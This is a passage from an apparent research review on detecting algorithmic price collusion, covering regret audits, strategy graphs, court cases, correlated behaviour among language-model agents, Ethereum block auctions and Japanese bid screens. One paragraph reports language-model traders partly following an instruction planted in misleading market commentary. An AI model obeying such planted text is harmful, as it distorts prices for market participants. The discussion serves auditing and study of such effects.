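The audit also assumes that a seller's cost never changes. A petrol station's wholesale cost changes often, and an honest station that passes the changes on to drivers could appear to have chosen the wrong price on many days. To avoid this, the auditor would need the station's cost for each round.

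The audit can also make the opposite error and pass a seller whose prices are too high. This happened in the paper's own simulation, where two sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and chose among 19 prices up to 0.95. Both used a simple Q-learning program that could not remember past prices. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above even the most profitable competitive outcome, which had prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

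At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.003, below the threshold. If the regulator considers a cost of 0.3 possible, the seller passes. This required no deception, because the programs had the correct costs and still arrived at prices that would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs.

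The simulation also shows that the theorem is far from practical use. In the formal audit, the auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret before comparing it with the threshold. With a 1% chance of a random price in each round and a 5% error rate, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, so no seller could pass. The comparison with 0.006 uses the estimate alone, so it has no guaranteed error rate.

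Hartline and colleagues would remedy this by having regulators investigate the industry and narrow the range of costs. Pricing software companies could also be required to log the costs their customers enter. This should help with accidental collusion, but sellers who agree to act as though their costs were higher would still pass the audit. Hartline and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that human sellers can already do this, and that the audit is meant only for the new problems that algorithms create. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Hartline's review of the wider theory, still lists unknown costs as a source of missed cases.

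Another objection is that collusion involves several sellers, while the audit examines one at a time. The authors consider this an advantage because a company can comply without knowing or controlling what its rivals do. They also point out that a seller who manipulates an honest rival into charging high prices must have regret of its own, so an auditor who tests both will catch the manipulator. This works only if the regulator audits every important seller in the market. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even then, such audits can pass bidders who profit from bidding alike.

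Passing the audit is also little guide to a seller's future behavior. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if it ended up with the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that no test based only on observed data could do better.

### Testing the programs or their settings

Some of these problems come from relying on sales records. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes examining the pricing programs directly. With learning switched off, the auditor checks what each seller's program would charge after every possible combination of recent prices, then draws an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow it. The resulting strategy graph shows how the programs return to their usual prices after a disturbance.

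Competitive programs tend to return directly to their usual prices. Programs that keep prices high by punishing price cuts usually pass through a combination of low prices first, so many of their return paths run through that combination. A small game with two sellers and three prices has nine price combinations and 101 equilibria. In every competitive equilibrium, each combination outside the usual prices was only on the path that started from it. In every fully collusive equilibrium, at least five of a possible eight paths ran through the same combination.

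Eschenbaum and Meylahn then tested 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen possible prices. The number of paths through the busiest point had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of the extra monopoly profit that the sellers captured. This is a fairly strong correlation, but it leaves more than half of the variation in that share unexplained. Eschenbaum and Meylahn do not set a cutoff for suspicion, so the method has no false-positive rate or power yet, and they recommend it only as a screen.

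The method cannot detect collusion in which a single price cut would end cooperation permanently. In the small game, 27 of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive contained this threat, although programs that learned by playing rarely developed it. The method would probably also miss the sellers in Hartline and colleagues' simulation, because a program that cannot remember past prices returns directly to its usual price from any other price, as a competitive program would, even if its usual price is too high.

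Access is also a practical obstacle, because the auditor needs every seller's program and has to confirm that each one is actually in use. With four sellers, fifteen possible prices each, and a memory of two rounds, the auditor would have to check about 2.6 billion price combinations. A program that draws its prices at random, as the regret audit requires, has no single next price to put on the graph.

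*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies choose their pricing programs' settings. The researchers simulated two Q-learning sellers with a million combinations of settings for how fast each program learns, how often it experiments and how much weight it gives future profits. Only one combination left neither company able to earn more by changing its own settings, and it produced noisy prices slightly above the competitive level. The researchers conclude that steady high prices require companies to coordinate their settings, which would be closer to an ordinary agreement.

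The test proposed by Carissimo and colleagues needs both sellers' price histories and a set of simulated prices for comparison. If the prices are too steady, differ too much between the sellers, or are far above the competitive level, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that each company chose its settings independently. Carissimo and colleagues outline the procedure but don't estimate its error rates.

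Rejection is weak evidence of collusion, because steady competitive prices also lead to it, and two honest sellers with different costs could easily charge different prices. The simulated market is also very simple, with no production costs and all customers going to the cheaper seller. The greatest limitation reported in the paper is not knowing which algorithms companies really use. The regret audit is far more general in this respect, since it requires no assumption about how the seller's program works.

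### What American courts look for

On 29 July 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a lawsuit in which guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that six hotels fixed room prices through Rainmaker, a pricing program from Cendyn. Alston & Bird's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Suit Against Atlantic City Hotels* (2026) describes this as the first time an appeals court has sided with plaintiffs in a class action over algorithmic price-fixing.

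The court ruled only on whether the guests' allegations are specific enough for the case to continue. According to Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026), the important allegations were that the hotels gave Cendyn current, confidential data on their prices and occupancy, received recommendations based on those data, and usually followed them. The court did not decide how the software works or whether anyone broke the law.

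In August 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of similar claims involving the same vendor. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible conflict the Supreme Court might have to resolve. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus among the courts that price-fixing claims can proceed if competitors allegedly contributed confidential data that the software pooled to make its recommendations. Under that consensus, sharing a program without pooling such data is not enough.

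An auditor can't tell from a seller's regret whether its software pooled confidential data. The audit lets sellers use any information they have and only checks that they respond to it in their own interest, so a hotel could pass while using its rivals' occupancy figures. Low regret would therefore be a poor defence in such a case.

High regret could be more useful to the plaintiffs. American courts can infer an agreement from similar behaviour if other evidence tends to rule out independent action. A hotel would provide some of that evidence if it kept following price recommendations that would lose it money unless its rivals followed theirs too. The plaintiffs would still have to rule out bad software as the explanation. They would also need records of the hotel's sales at other prices, which it would not have if it had never experimented.

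Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that the law should not ban all exchange of useful information between algorithms. They prove that in some repeated games, programs from a broad class cannot learn to respond well to one another without generating such information through their own play. A complete ban would therefore rule out some programs that compete well.

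The proof uses specially constructed games in which the information comes from the results of play rather than from confidential files. It is a good argument against banning everything that algorithms might infer from a market, but it doesn't weaken the case against pooling hotels' private data. The paper itself recommends closer scrutiny of shared vendors and pooled data, together with a legal safe harbour for algorithms that pass statistical tests. A safe harbour would give the regret audit a clear legal use, because companies would have a reason to vary their prices at random and keep the logs that an auditor needs.

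## How alike copies of one language model trade and forecast

The regret audit examines one seller at a time, so it can't show whether many agents lean the same way. To find that out, an auditor has to compare agents with one another, and first needs to know how closely their decisions move together when nobody is steering them. Three experiments from 2026 measured this ambient dependence among language models, with very different results. Copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.70 when they bet on factual questions, but only about 0.05 when they bid in an auction.

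Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can do harm even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces. Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a slightly more accurate ranking from a vendor. If both use the vendor's ranking, the firm that hires second gets the second choice on that list. If it had made its own ranking, its first choice would often have been someone else who was still available.

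The proof needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would hire better people if neither used it. The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reported an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concluded that there was no grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

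### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, so the price reflects how likely they think that answer is. Begin and colleagues ran such markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The copies took turns trading for three rounds per question. They could see the current price and bet on an answer when their confidence in it was higher than its price.

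The researchers scored each agent 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then correlated the agents' scores across 50 questions. The average correlation was 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That average includes honest agents from markets where other traders had instructions to bet against the truth. In markets with only honest agents, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.66, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

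Adding agents did not improve the market's accuracy. With 5 to 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, about the same as the 70% a single agent achieved, and the effective number stayed below 1.5.

Copies of the same model gave similar answers even when they answered separately. The average correlation between copies was 0.68 across four small models, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Between different models it was 0.40. Any copying among agents who see the same price is therefore probably not the main cause of the similarity.

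Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to favour the preferred answer in each pair it is shown. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In a third pair, from Princeton, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version did barely better than guessing, and independent guesses don't correlate.

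Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44.

### Why copies fail on the same questions

Copies that answer separately have no way to influence each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that their errors still correlate if some questions are harder for the model than others. Let p be the chance that one copy answers a given question correctly, and p̄ its average over all questions. Then

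correlation = Var(p)/[p̄(1 − p̄)]

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of 70 questions and a 10% chance on each of another 30. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.72 between copies that don't interact, which is close to the measured figure. The formula also suggests why preference training and low temperatures raise the correlation. Both make a model more consistent, which pushes p toward 0 or 1.

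Adding more copies can't fix this, because a vote among them produces the answer the model gives most often. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30 and found that voting added almost nothing when the agents answered directly.

High correlations between different companies' models can have an even simpler cause, which is that their errors are measured against the same outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If 30% of events happen, and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of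 0.2, their errors will still correlate at 0.84. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models reason alike, and the comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

Other measures suggest that different models do share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

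In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. Shuffling each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the correlation to 0.06. Human disagreement therefore explains little of the correlation, although the models may find the same questions hard for other reasons.

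### Traders who react to the same cues

Ross and colleagues studied trading decisions, which have no answer key. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that differed in recent trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between price and fair value. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and correlated the residuals with those of every other model.

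Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, strongly predicted its correlation, and the regression explained 58% of the variation. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they were not independent, and the reported significance is probably overstated. Weaker models may also respond more erratically, which would lower their correlation with anything.

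The variance of the models' average residual could not fall below 0.010, however many models were combined. That is about half the variance for a single model, 0.021, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models' residuals. Averaging even an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Both steps in the calculation probably make the models look more alike than real traders using them would be. Averaging five responses removes much of the randomness in a single decision. If half of a single response's variance were random, a correlation of 0.29 between single responses would become 0.48 after averaging. The other step removed only the effect of the price gap, so the correlation still includes reactions to trends and analysts' views, which many human traders would share.

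Such shared reactions can distort prices, as in the simulated market with misleading commentary. When the commentary was neutral, every order by the language models pushed the price toward the asset's true value. When it was misleading and language models made up the whole market, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet. The misleading commentary also included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate of fair value, so the experiment partly measured how readily agents follow instructions in what they read. Each market contained copies of only one language model, so the results don't show whether mixing models would have helped.

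### Bidders with little in common

The lowest correlations come from Xu and colleagues, who gave each of twenty models from nineteen developers three different prompts. The resulting 60 agents bid on the same 200 invented orders at each of five temperatures, in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. This gave 60 pairs of agents running the same model and 1,710 pairs running different models.

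The researchers calculated the residuals for three auditors. The first knew only each order's size and volatility. The second knew all six features, including urgency and the number of competing bidders. The third also allowed for squares and combinations of the features and predicted each bid with a formula fitted to other bids.

| What the auditor allows for | Same model, temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Different models, temperature 0.3 |
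|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.147 | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.084 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Six features, squares and combinations | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.009 | −0.008 | −0.004 | 0.0001 |

At a temperature of 0.3, about half of the correlation the first auditor found between copies came from their shared response to information that auditor lacked. The strictest auditor's estimate was 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). This is modest evidence of coupling, because the strictest auditor's interval includes zero at the other four temperatures. Estimates for individual developers also varied widely, from −0.05 to 0.17.

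As with the forecasters, the copies presumably made their random choices separately. If so, any remaining correlation must come from the copies reacting to the orders in similar ways that the auditor's formula misses. Higher temperatures add separate randomness to each bid, and bids were almost twice as dispersed at 1.4 as at 0. This would lower the correlation even if the shared reaction stayed the same size. Xu and colleagues suggest raising the temperature to reduce coupling, but that could leave a shared tilt in the average bid unchanged.

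### Reconciling the estimates

Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with forecasting by saying that forecasts have a right answer, which all competent models approach, while bidders can follow different strategies. This is only part of the explanation, because models that approach the right answer should make smaller errors, and small errors need not be correlated.

A right answer matters mainly because it lets researchers measure errors without modelling the agent's behaviour. A bid has no right answer, so the auction auditor has to predict each bid from the order's features and study the difference between the actual bid and the prediction. The forecasting experiments don't subtract a comparable prediction. If Begin and colleagues had subtracted the model's average score on each question, the correlation between copies that answered separately would have been about zero. Their correlation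 of 0.70 measures how often copies fail together, while the auction's 0.053 measures how much copies have in common beyond what an outsider can predict.

The findings about models from the same company conflict less than they seem to. Ross and colleagues found that two such models were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, but they did not compare copies of one model. Xu and colleagues found coupling only between copies, and nearly all their other pairs combined models from different companies.

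The lack of a provider effect is also weak evidence. The appendix to the trading study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on another leaderboard and found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) likewise found that, for events after the models' training data ended, errors had an average correlation of 0.75 among four Claude models but 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models.

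The gap between different models' correlation in trading (about 0.48) and in bidding (almost none) is harder to explain. The auditor's knowledge can't fully account for it, because even the auditor with only two features found just 0.023. Averaging the responses probably contributed, and the analysts' views may have too, by pushing every model in the same direction. Capability may also matter, since the bidders included small or old models such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. If stronger models are more alike, as Ross and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found, bidding agents built on current models may have more in common.

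How much an economy gains from having more AI providers depends partly on how similar their models' views are. Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, models investment advice from chatbots and estimates that, at current market shares, millions of clients' agents are equivalent to about 2.0 independent decision-makers. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise this only to 3.5. The calculation assumes that 48% of the variation in models' views is common to all providers. If none of it were, the estimate would be 2.5 at current market shares and could rise without limit as the number of providers grew.

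Dependence can also change while the models stay the same. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that copies of one model made varied price predictions in simulated asset markets but coordinated somewhat during bubbles. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five agents from each of three small models in one market and changed only the wording of the news. Adding explanations to a layoff announcement raised the Mistral agents' share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, and all 15 agents together went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders. An auditor therefore can't tell which models are behind today's orders just from knowing which ones traders have installed.

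All these experiments used artificial tasks, and many used small models. Real markets may also reward agents for acting alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes the similarity models have by default from the additional similarity that arises when agents have a reason to coordinate. The quiz and bidding experiments mostly measure default similarity.

### What dependence does to an audit

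Pooling many agents makes a shared bias easier to detect if the auditor has a reliable baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* used known outcomes as the baseline and found that all three models overestimated the probability of events by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, even though nobody had steered them. Each model's bias was more than four standard errors from zero.

Shared noise limits how much pooling helps. The table applies the measured correlations to the thousand agents in the pricing example. Correlations between quiz errors may not carry over to prices, so the rows only illustrate how wide the range is.

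| Correlations taken from | Models running the 1,000 agents | Effective number of agents | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding (0.053 within a model, 0 between models) | One | 19 | 830 |
| Bidding | Twenty, in equal shares | 278 | 56 |
| Quiz answers (0.68 within, 0.40 between) | One | 1.5 | 10,500 |
| Quiz answers | Twenty, in equal shares | 2.4 | 6,400 |

Shared noise can also make innocent agents look coordinated. Suppose an auditor assumes that honest bidders are independent and tests two innocent bidders whose residuals have a correlation of 0.053. After about 2,200 rounds, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of flagging them. An auditor who knows only two features of each order would see a correlation of 0.110 and have the same chance of flagging them after about 510 rounds.

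These experiments don't measure the ambient correlation precisely enough for an auditor to subtract it. In the pricing example, a push that changes direction adds 0.0004 to the correlation, and the confidence interval around the bidding estimate is 120 times as wide as that.

An auditor with access to the model can do better by running it many times on the same inputs, without the suspected instruction or planted text, and subtracting its average response from the copies' observed behavior. This removes the copies' shared quirks and leaves the effect of the instruction or text. It would miss steering trained into the model, because the test runs would have the same tilt. Using a different model as the baseline could reveal that tilt, but honest models also differ from one another, as the Gemini and Claude sellers' opening prices did in Lee's pricing experiment.

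## Ethereum's block auction, where honest bidders already move together

The language-model experiments measured ambient dependence in artificial tasks. Xu and colleagues, who ran the bidding experiment, also measured it in a real market, the auction for the right to fill the next Ethereum block. They found that bidders they had no particular reason to suspect could have correlations of 0.5 or more.

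Ethereum is a public record of transactions in the digital currency ether (ETH), and it grows by one block about every twelve seconds. The network picks a participant, called the proposer, to supply each block. Choosing and ordering a block's transactions can be worth a lot of money, so specialist companies called builders assemble competing blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. The winning builder keeps whatever the block earns beyond the bid.

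Bids go through intermediaries called relays. According to Flashbots' *Relay Fundamentals*, a relay checks that each block is valid and that it pays the proposer what the builder promised, forwards the highest valid bid to the proposer, and publishes data on the bids it received. *ePBS, distilled* (mike, 2026) explains that about 90% of blocks come from this auction. The largest relays broadcast the highest bid in real time, and builders adjust their bids in response. The auction ends without warning when the proposer signs a bid.

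Public records list each bid's value, arrival time, relay and builder. Builders keep the same identity from one auction to the next, so an auditor can compare any two builders over thousands of auctions. Xu and colleagues know of no other free, public and live market where both sides have lasting identities.

### What one bidder's record leaves out

Suppose two bidders each submit a bid that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below x is x², so the expected highest bid is

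∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3

If the two bids are always identical, the highest bid equals either one, so its expected value is 1/2. The seller loses a quarter of the revenue, although the distribution of each bidder's bids is unchanged.

A single bidder's record has the same distribution whether the bidders are dependent or independent, so a test that uses only that record must flag the bidder equally often in both cases. If its false-positive rate is 5%, its power is also 5%, however long the record. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of up to 10,000 rounds. Six single-record statistics separated dependent bidders from independent ones barely better than chance, while a test of the correlation between two bidders' residuals detected the dependence every time.

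The record also includes the order of the bids. If whatever moves two bidders together lasts for several rounds, each bidder's unusually high bids will come in runs, which a single-record test can detect. The limit also doesn't apply to tests that use other participants' records, such as Youle's Libor test, which compared each bank's submission with those of the other banks.

Weaker dependence costs the seller less. If two bids come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the higher one exceeds the mean by an average of

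σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

If σ is 5% of the price, this is about 2.8% of the price for independent bids. A correlation of 0.053, the figure for copies of one language model in the bidding experiment, would reduce it by about 0.08% of the price. This reduction is nearly as large as the 0.1% nudge in the pricing example, and no test of a single agent's prices would detect it.

Bidders who bid alike don't always gain what the seller loses, because they win less often against outsiders, who may get some of the benefit. In the paper's main simulations, dependent bidders still gained because the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably. Against an outsider who always bid the same amount, both the seller and the dependent bidders lost.

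### How alike the builders were

The Ethereum data cover 24 days and contain 77,684 bids by 39 builders in 5,408 auctions, about 3% of the auctions in that time. The researchers subtracted from each bid what they could predict from the auction, the builder's usual level and its usual response to public information. This left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained. They then correlated the residuals of each pair of builders, and 164 pairs shared at least 1,000 auctions.

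A screen that flags only 5% of honest pairs needs a threshold at the 95th percentile of honest pairs' correlations. That percentile was 0.909 in the actual data, compared with 0.050 when the researchers shuffled the residuals to make the builders independent.

A longer record does not lower the actual figure much. The table shows the researchers' results for different numbers of auctions from the same 55 pairs of builders.

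| Auctions used for each pair | 95th percentile, actual data | 95th percentile, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

The shuffled figures are close to 1.645/√n, the sampling error expected from n auctions between independent bidders, so they shrink toward zero as n grows. The actual figures barely change because the builders do bid alike, and more data only makes the estimate of that similarity more precise.

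Builders have several innocent reasons to bid alike. They watch the same broadcast of highest bids and compete for many of the same transactions. Some also share transactions openly. Beaverbuild, formerly one of the two largest builders, did so when it joined a network called BuilderNet, according to Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*. One company can also lawfully bid under several identities, and one operator in the data had six.

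Xu and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.909 to 0.81 by removing pairs that ownership labels linked to one operator, and then to 0.50 by removing pairs that tended to submit bids at the same time. Subtracting the five strongest patterns shared by the builders' bids lowered the threshold only to 0.825. It also doubled the figure for shuffled data, so the test became noisier.

The 0.50 figure depends on the assumption that builders who submit together share equipment. They might instead be competitors reacting to the same broadcast, in which case 0.50 is too low. The 0.81 figure is also uncertain, because the labels covered only nine of the 39 builders. The 95th percentile of 164 pairs depends mostly on the eight or so with the highest correlations, so a few missing labels could change it a lot. Nobody has confirmed that the remaining pairs were honest, and if some were colluding, the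 true threshold for honest pairs is lower.

Even a threshold of 0.50 would miss small nudges. Suppose two builders' honest residuals are independent and a shared push moves both in the same direction. The push raises their correlation to 0.50 only if it accounts for half the variance of their residuals, which makes it as large as the ordinary scatter. In the pricing example, the push would have to be 5%, fifty times the 0.1% nudge.

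Using one day of bids, Xu and colleagues estimate that two bidders with a correlation of about 0.50 would cost sellers 0.46% of revenue, and five would cost them 4.57%. They calculate that the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.81 are 20 to 32 times the threshold needed for independent bidders, but this assumes 20,000 auctions, far more than the data contain. The two thresholds are only about six to nine times the equivalent threshold from the shuffled data, 0.088.

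An auditor might do better by comparing each pair with its own past. With 3,000 auctions before a given date and 3,000 after it, a one-sided test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correlation from zero to about 0.06, and more data would make the test more sensitive. But the method works only if honest pairs' correlations stay stable for months, which 24 days of data can't establish. A builder that joined a network like BuilderNet would also set off a false alarm.

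In the first half of 2026, the most valuable 0.1% of auctions accounted for about a quarter of all payments to proposers, according to mike's figures. A sample of 5,408 auctions would include only about five of these, so a pair's overall correlation is weak evidence of how the two builders bid when the most money was at stake.

### Counting decision-makers

A single operator owned both identities in each of five pairs in the data, so the pairs were lawful, but a collusion screen would flag them first. Their bids had correlations of up to 0.992, yet they rarely overtook each other at the top of the auction. Xu and colleagues know of no statistic that would separate such pairs from a conspiracy, and propose counting the market's independent decision-makers instead.

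Correlated bids can help identify builders that share an operator. On one day with 48 builders, ownership labels identified 24 pairs with a common operator. Flagging every pair with a correlation above 0.80 found 23 of the 24 (95.8%), along with 5.4% of the other pairs. A randomly chosen pair with a common operator had a higher correlation than a randomly chosen other pair 95.1% of the time. But the 24 pairs belonged to six operators, so the 95% confidence interval for that last figure is wide, from 75.4% to 99.3%.

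Most pairs do not have a common operator, so false alarms are again a problem. Forty-eight builders make 1,128 possible pairs. If all the builders bid often enough to compare, the screen would flag about 60 pairs without a known common operator and only 23 with one. Some of the 60 might have a common operator, since only 24 of the 48 builders are labeled. The labels come from winning blocks, so a builder that never wins cannot be labeled.

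The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares. A bidder's share is the fraction of the time it had the highest bid. If n bidders have equal shares, the index is 1/n, so 1 divided by the index gives the number of equal bidders that would produce the same concentration.

| How the researchers grouped one day's bids | Number of groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
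|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| By labelled operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| By labelled operator and correlated bids | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Most of the change comes from the labels. Grouping by correlated bids alone raised the index by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. At one setting, it split one operator's five identities between groups and merged two operators that the labels treated as separate.

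The highest recorded bid also doesn't always win, because builders can submit bids too late or cancel them, according to a reply in *Winning bid metric from bidtraces API*. A builder's share of blocks won can therefore differ from its share of highest bids. An undated snapshot in Rated's *PBS Landscape* shows Titan with 50.57% of blocks, BuilderNet with 29.90% and Quasar with 15.50%. These shares give a concentration index of about 0.37, equivalent to 2.7 equal builders. The snapshot and the bids come from different periods, but counting 40 identities would badly overestimate the number of serious competitors.

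Counting owners could mislead an auditor of AI agents, because if ten companies ran the same model, the effective number of agents could be far below ten. The owner count shows who is responsible, and the effective number shows how many agents a single bias in a model could affect, but neither shows whether anyone is steering.

It is also unclear how far the Ethereum threshold applies to AI agents. Block builders don't run language models, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and they compete in an auction that broadcasts the leading bid. Agents that set prices without seeing one another's might have much less ambient dependence. The study is good evidence that auditors have to measure this dependence in each market, but they can't infer much from it about how large the dependence is elsewhere.

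### Missing bids in Japan

Some screens work even when honest bidders move together. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) studies Japanese public works auctions, where the construction firm with the lowest sealed bid wins and is paid what it bid. The data include about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national government auctions.

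For each bid, they calculated

margin = (own bid − lowest rival bid)/reserve price

where the reserve price is the most the government will pay. A negative margin means that the firm won. In a competitive market, many margins should be close to zero, with narrow wins and narrow losses. In the Japanese data surprisingly few were. The winner was often well below everyone else.

This is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have asked for more and still won. Let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of b, and let c be its cost. If b is the firm's best bid, no higher bid b′ can give a higher expected profit, so

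(b − c)D(b) ≥ (b′ − c)D(b′)

Rearranging gives

bD(b) − b′D(b′) ≥ c[D(b) − D(b′)] ≥ 0

The last step holds because costs are not negative and a higher bid cannot improve the chance of winning. So if a competitive firm bids more, its bid multiplied by its chance of winning cannot rise. If raising all of a firm's bids by 1% would reduce its share of wins by less than about 1%, the firm was not bidding competitively.

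The auditor doesn't need to know the firm's costs, and those costs may move together with its rivals' in any way, so ambient dependence does not cause false alarms here. The limit on single-record tests also doesn't apply, because the screen compares each bid with the lowest rival bid.

Auctions in the city of Tsuchiura before October 2009, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, show how the screen works. Raising a bid by 0.08% would have barely changed the chance of winning, while cutting it by 2% would have increased the chance from 22.6% to 66.2%. Firms with low costs should therefore have cut their bids, while those with high costs should have raised them because they had little profit to lose.

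Chassang and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on the share of bids that could have been competitive. In Tsuchiura the limit was 87% when they considered only higher bids. It fell to 40% when they also considered lower bids and assumed that firms charged at least 2.5% more than their costs. Both limits hold at 95% confidence.

The same method can test individual firms. Among the 30 most active firms in each set of auctions, the limit was below 100% for 18 in the city data and 24 in the national data. If all 30 had been competitive, a test with 95% confidence should have flagged only one or two. The screen flagged city firms from records of only 187 to 347 auctions each, far fewer than the nudge calculations require, because the deviations were large. Even so, the lowest limit for any city firm was 86%.

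Some outside evidence suggests that the screen detects collusion. Japan's Fair Trade Commission investigated four groups of firms in the national data. In three of them, the gap around zero disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth group, which made pre-stressed concrete, initially denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time. The gap was also smaller in auctions where firms bid less than 80% of the reserve price. Collusion is less likely in those auctions because it normally raises prices.

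Failing the test does not prove collusion. A firm with wrong beliefs about its rivals could also fail, and the test cannot distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit cooperation. Simple mistakes explain the whole pattern less convincingly, because random errors would tend to fill the gap around zero.

Cartels could submit more close bids to hide the gap, but then the losers would have more to gain by undercutting the winner. Other screens use close bids directly. In *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019) compared firms that had barely won with firms that had barely lost. In a competitive auction, luck should largely decide which of these firms win, so both groups should have similar amounts of work on hand. If the narrow winners consistently have less, the firms may be taking turns.

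Firms can still adapt to a screen. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) told some firms that their bids had failed a screen for bid-rigging. Afterwards the screen was less able to detect them, although other evidence suggested that they were still colluding.

The missing-bids screen doesn't transfer directly to Ethereum. A construction firm cannot gain more from winning than the amount it bids, because its costs cannot be negative. A block's value has no such limit. If a builder expects to earn 100 ETH from a block, it may reasonably bid far more than its closest rival to avoid losing it. To use the screen, an auditor would first have to estimate the most each block could be worth to each builder.

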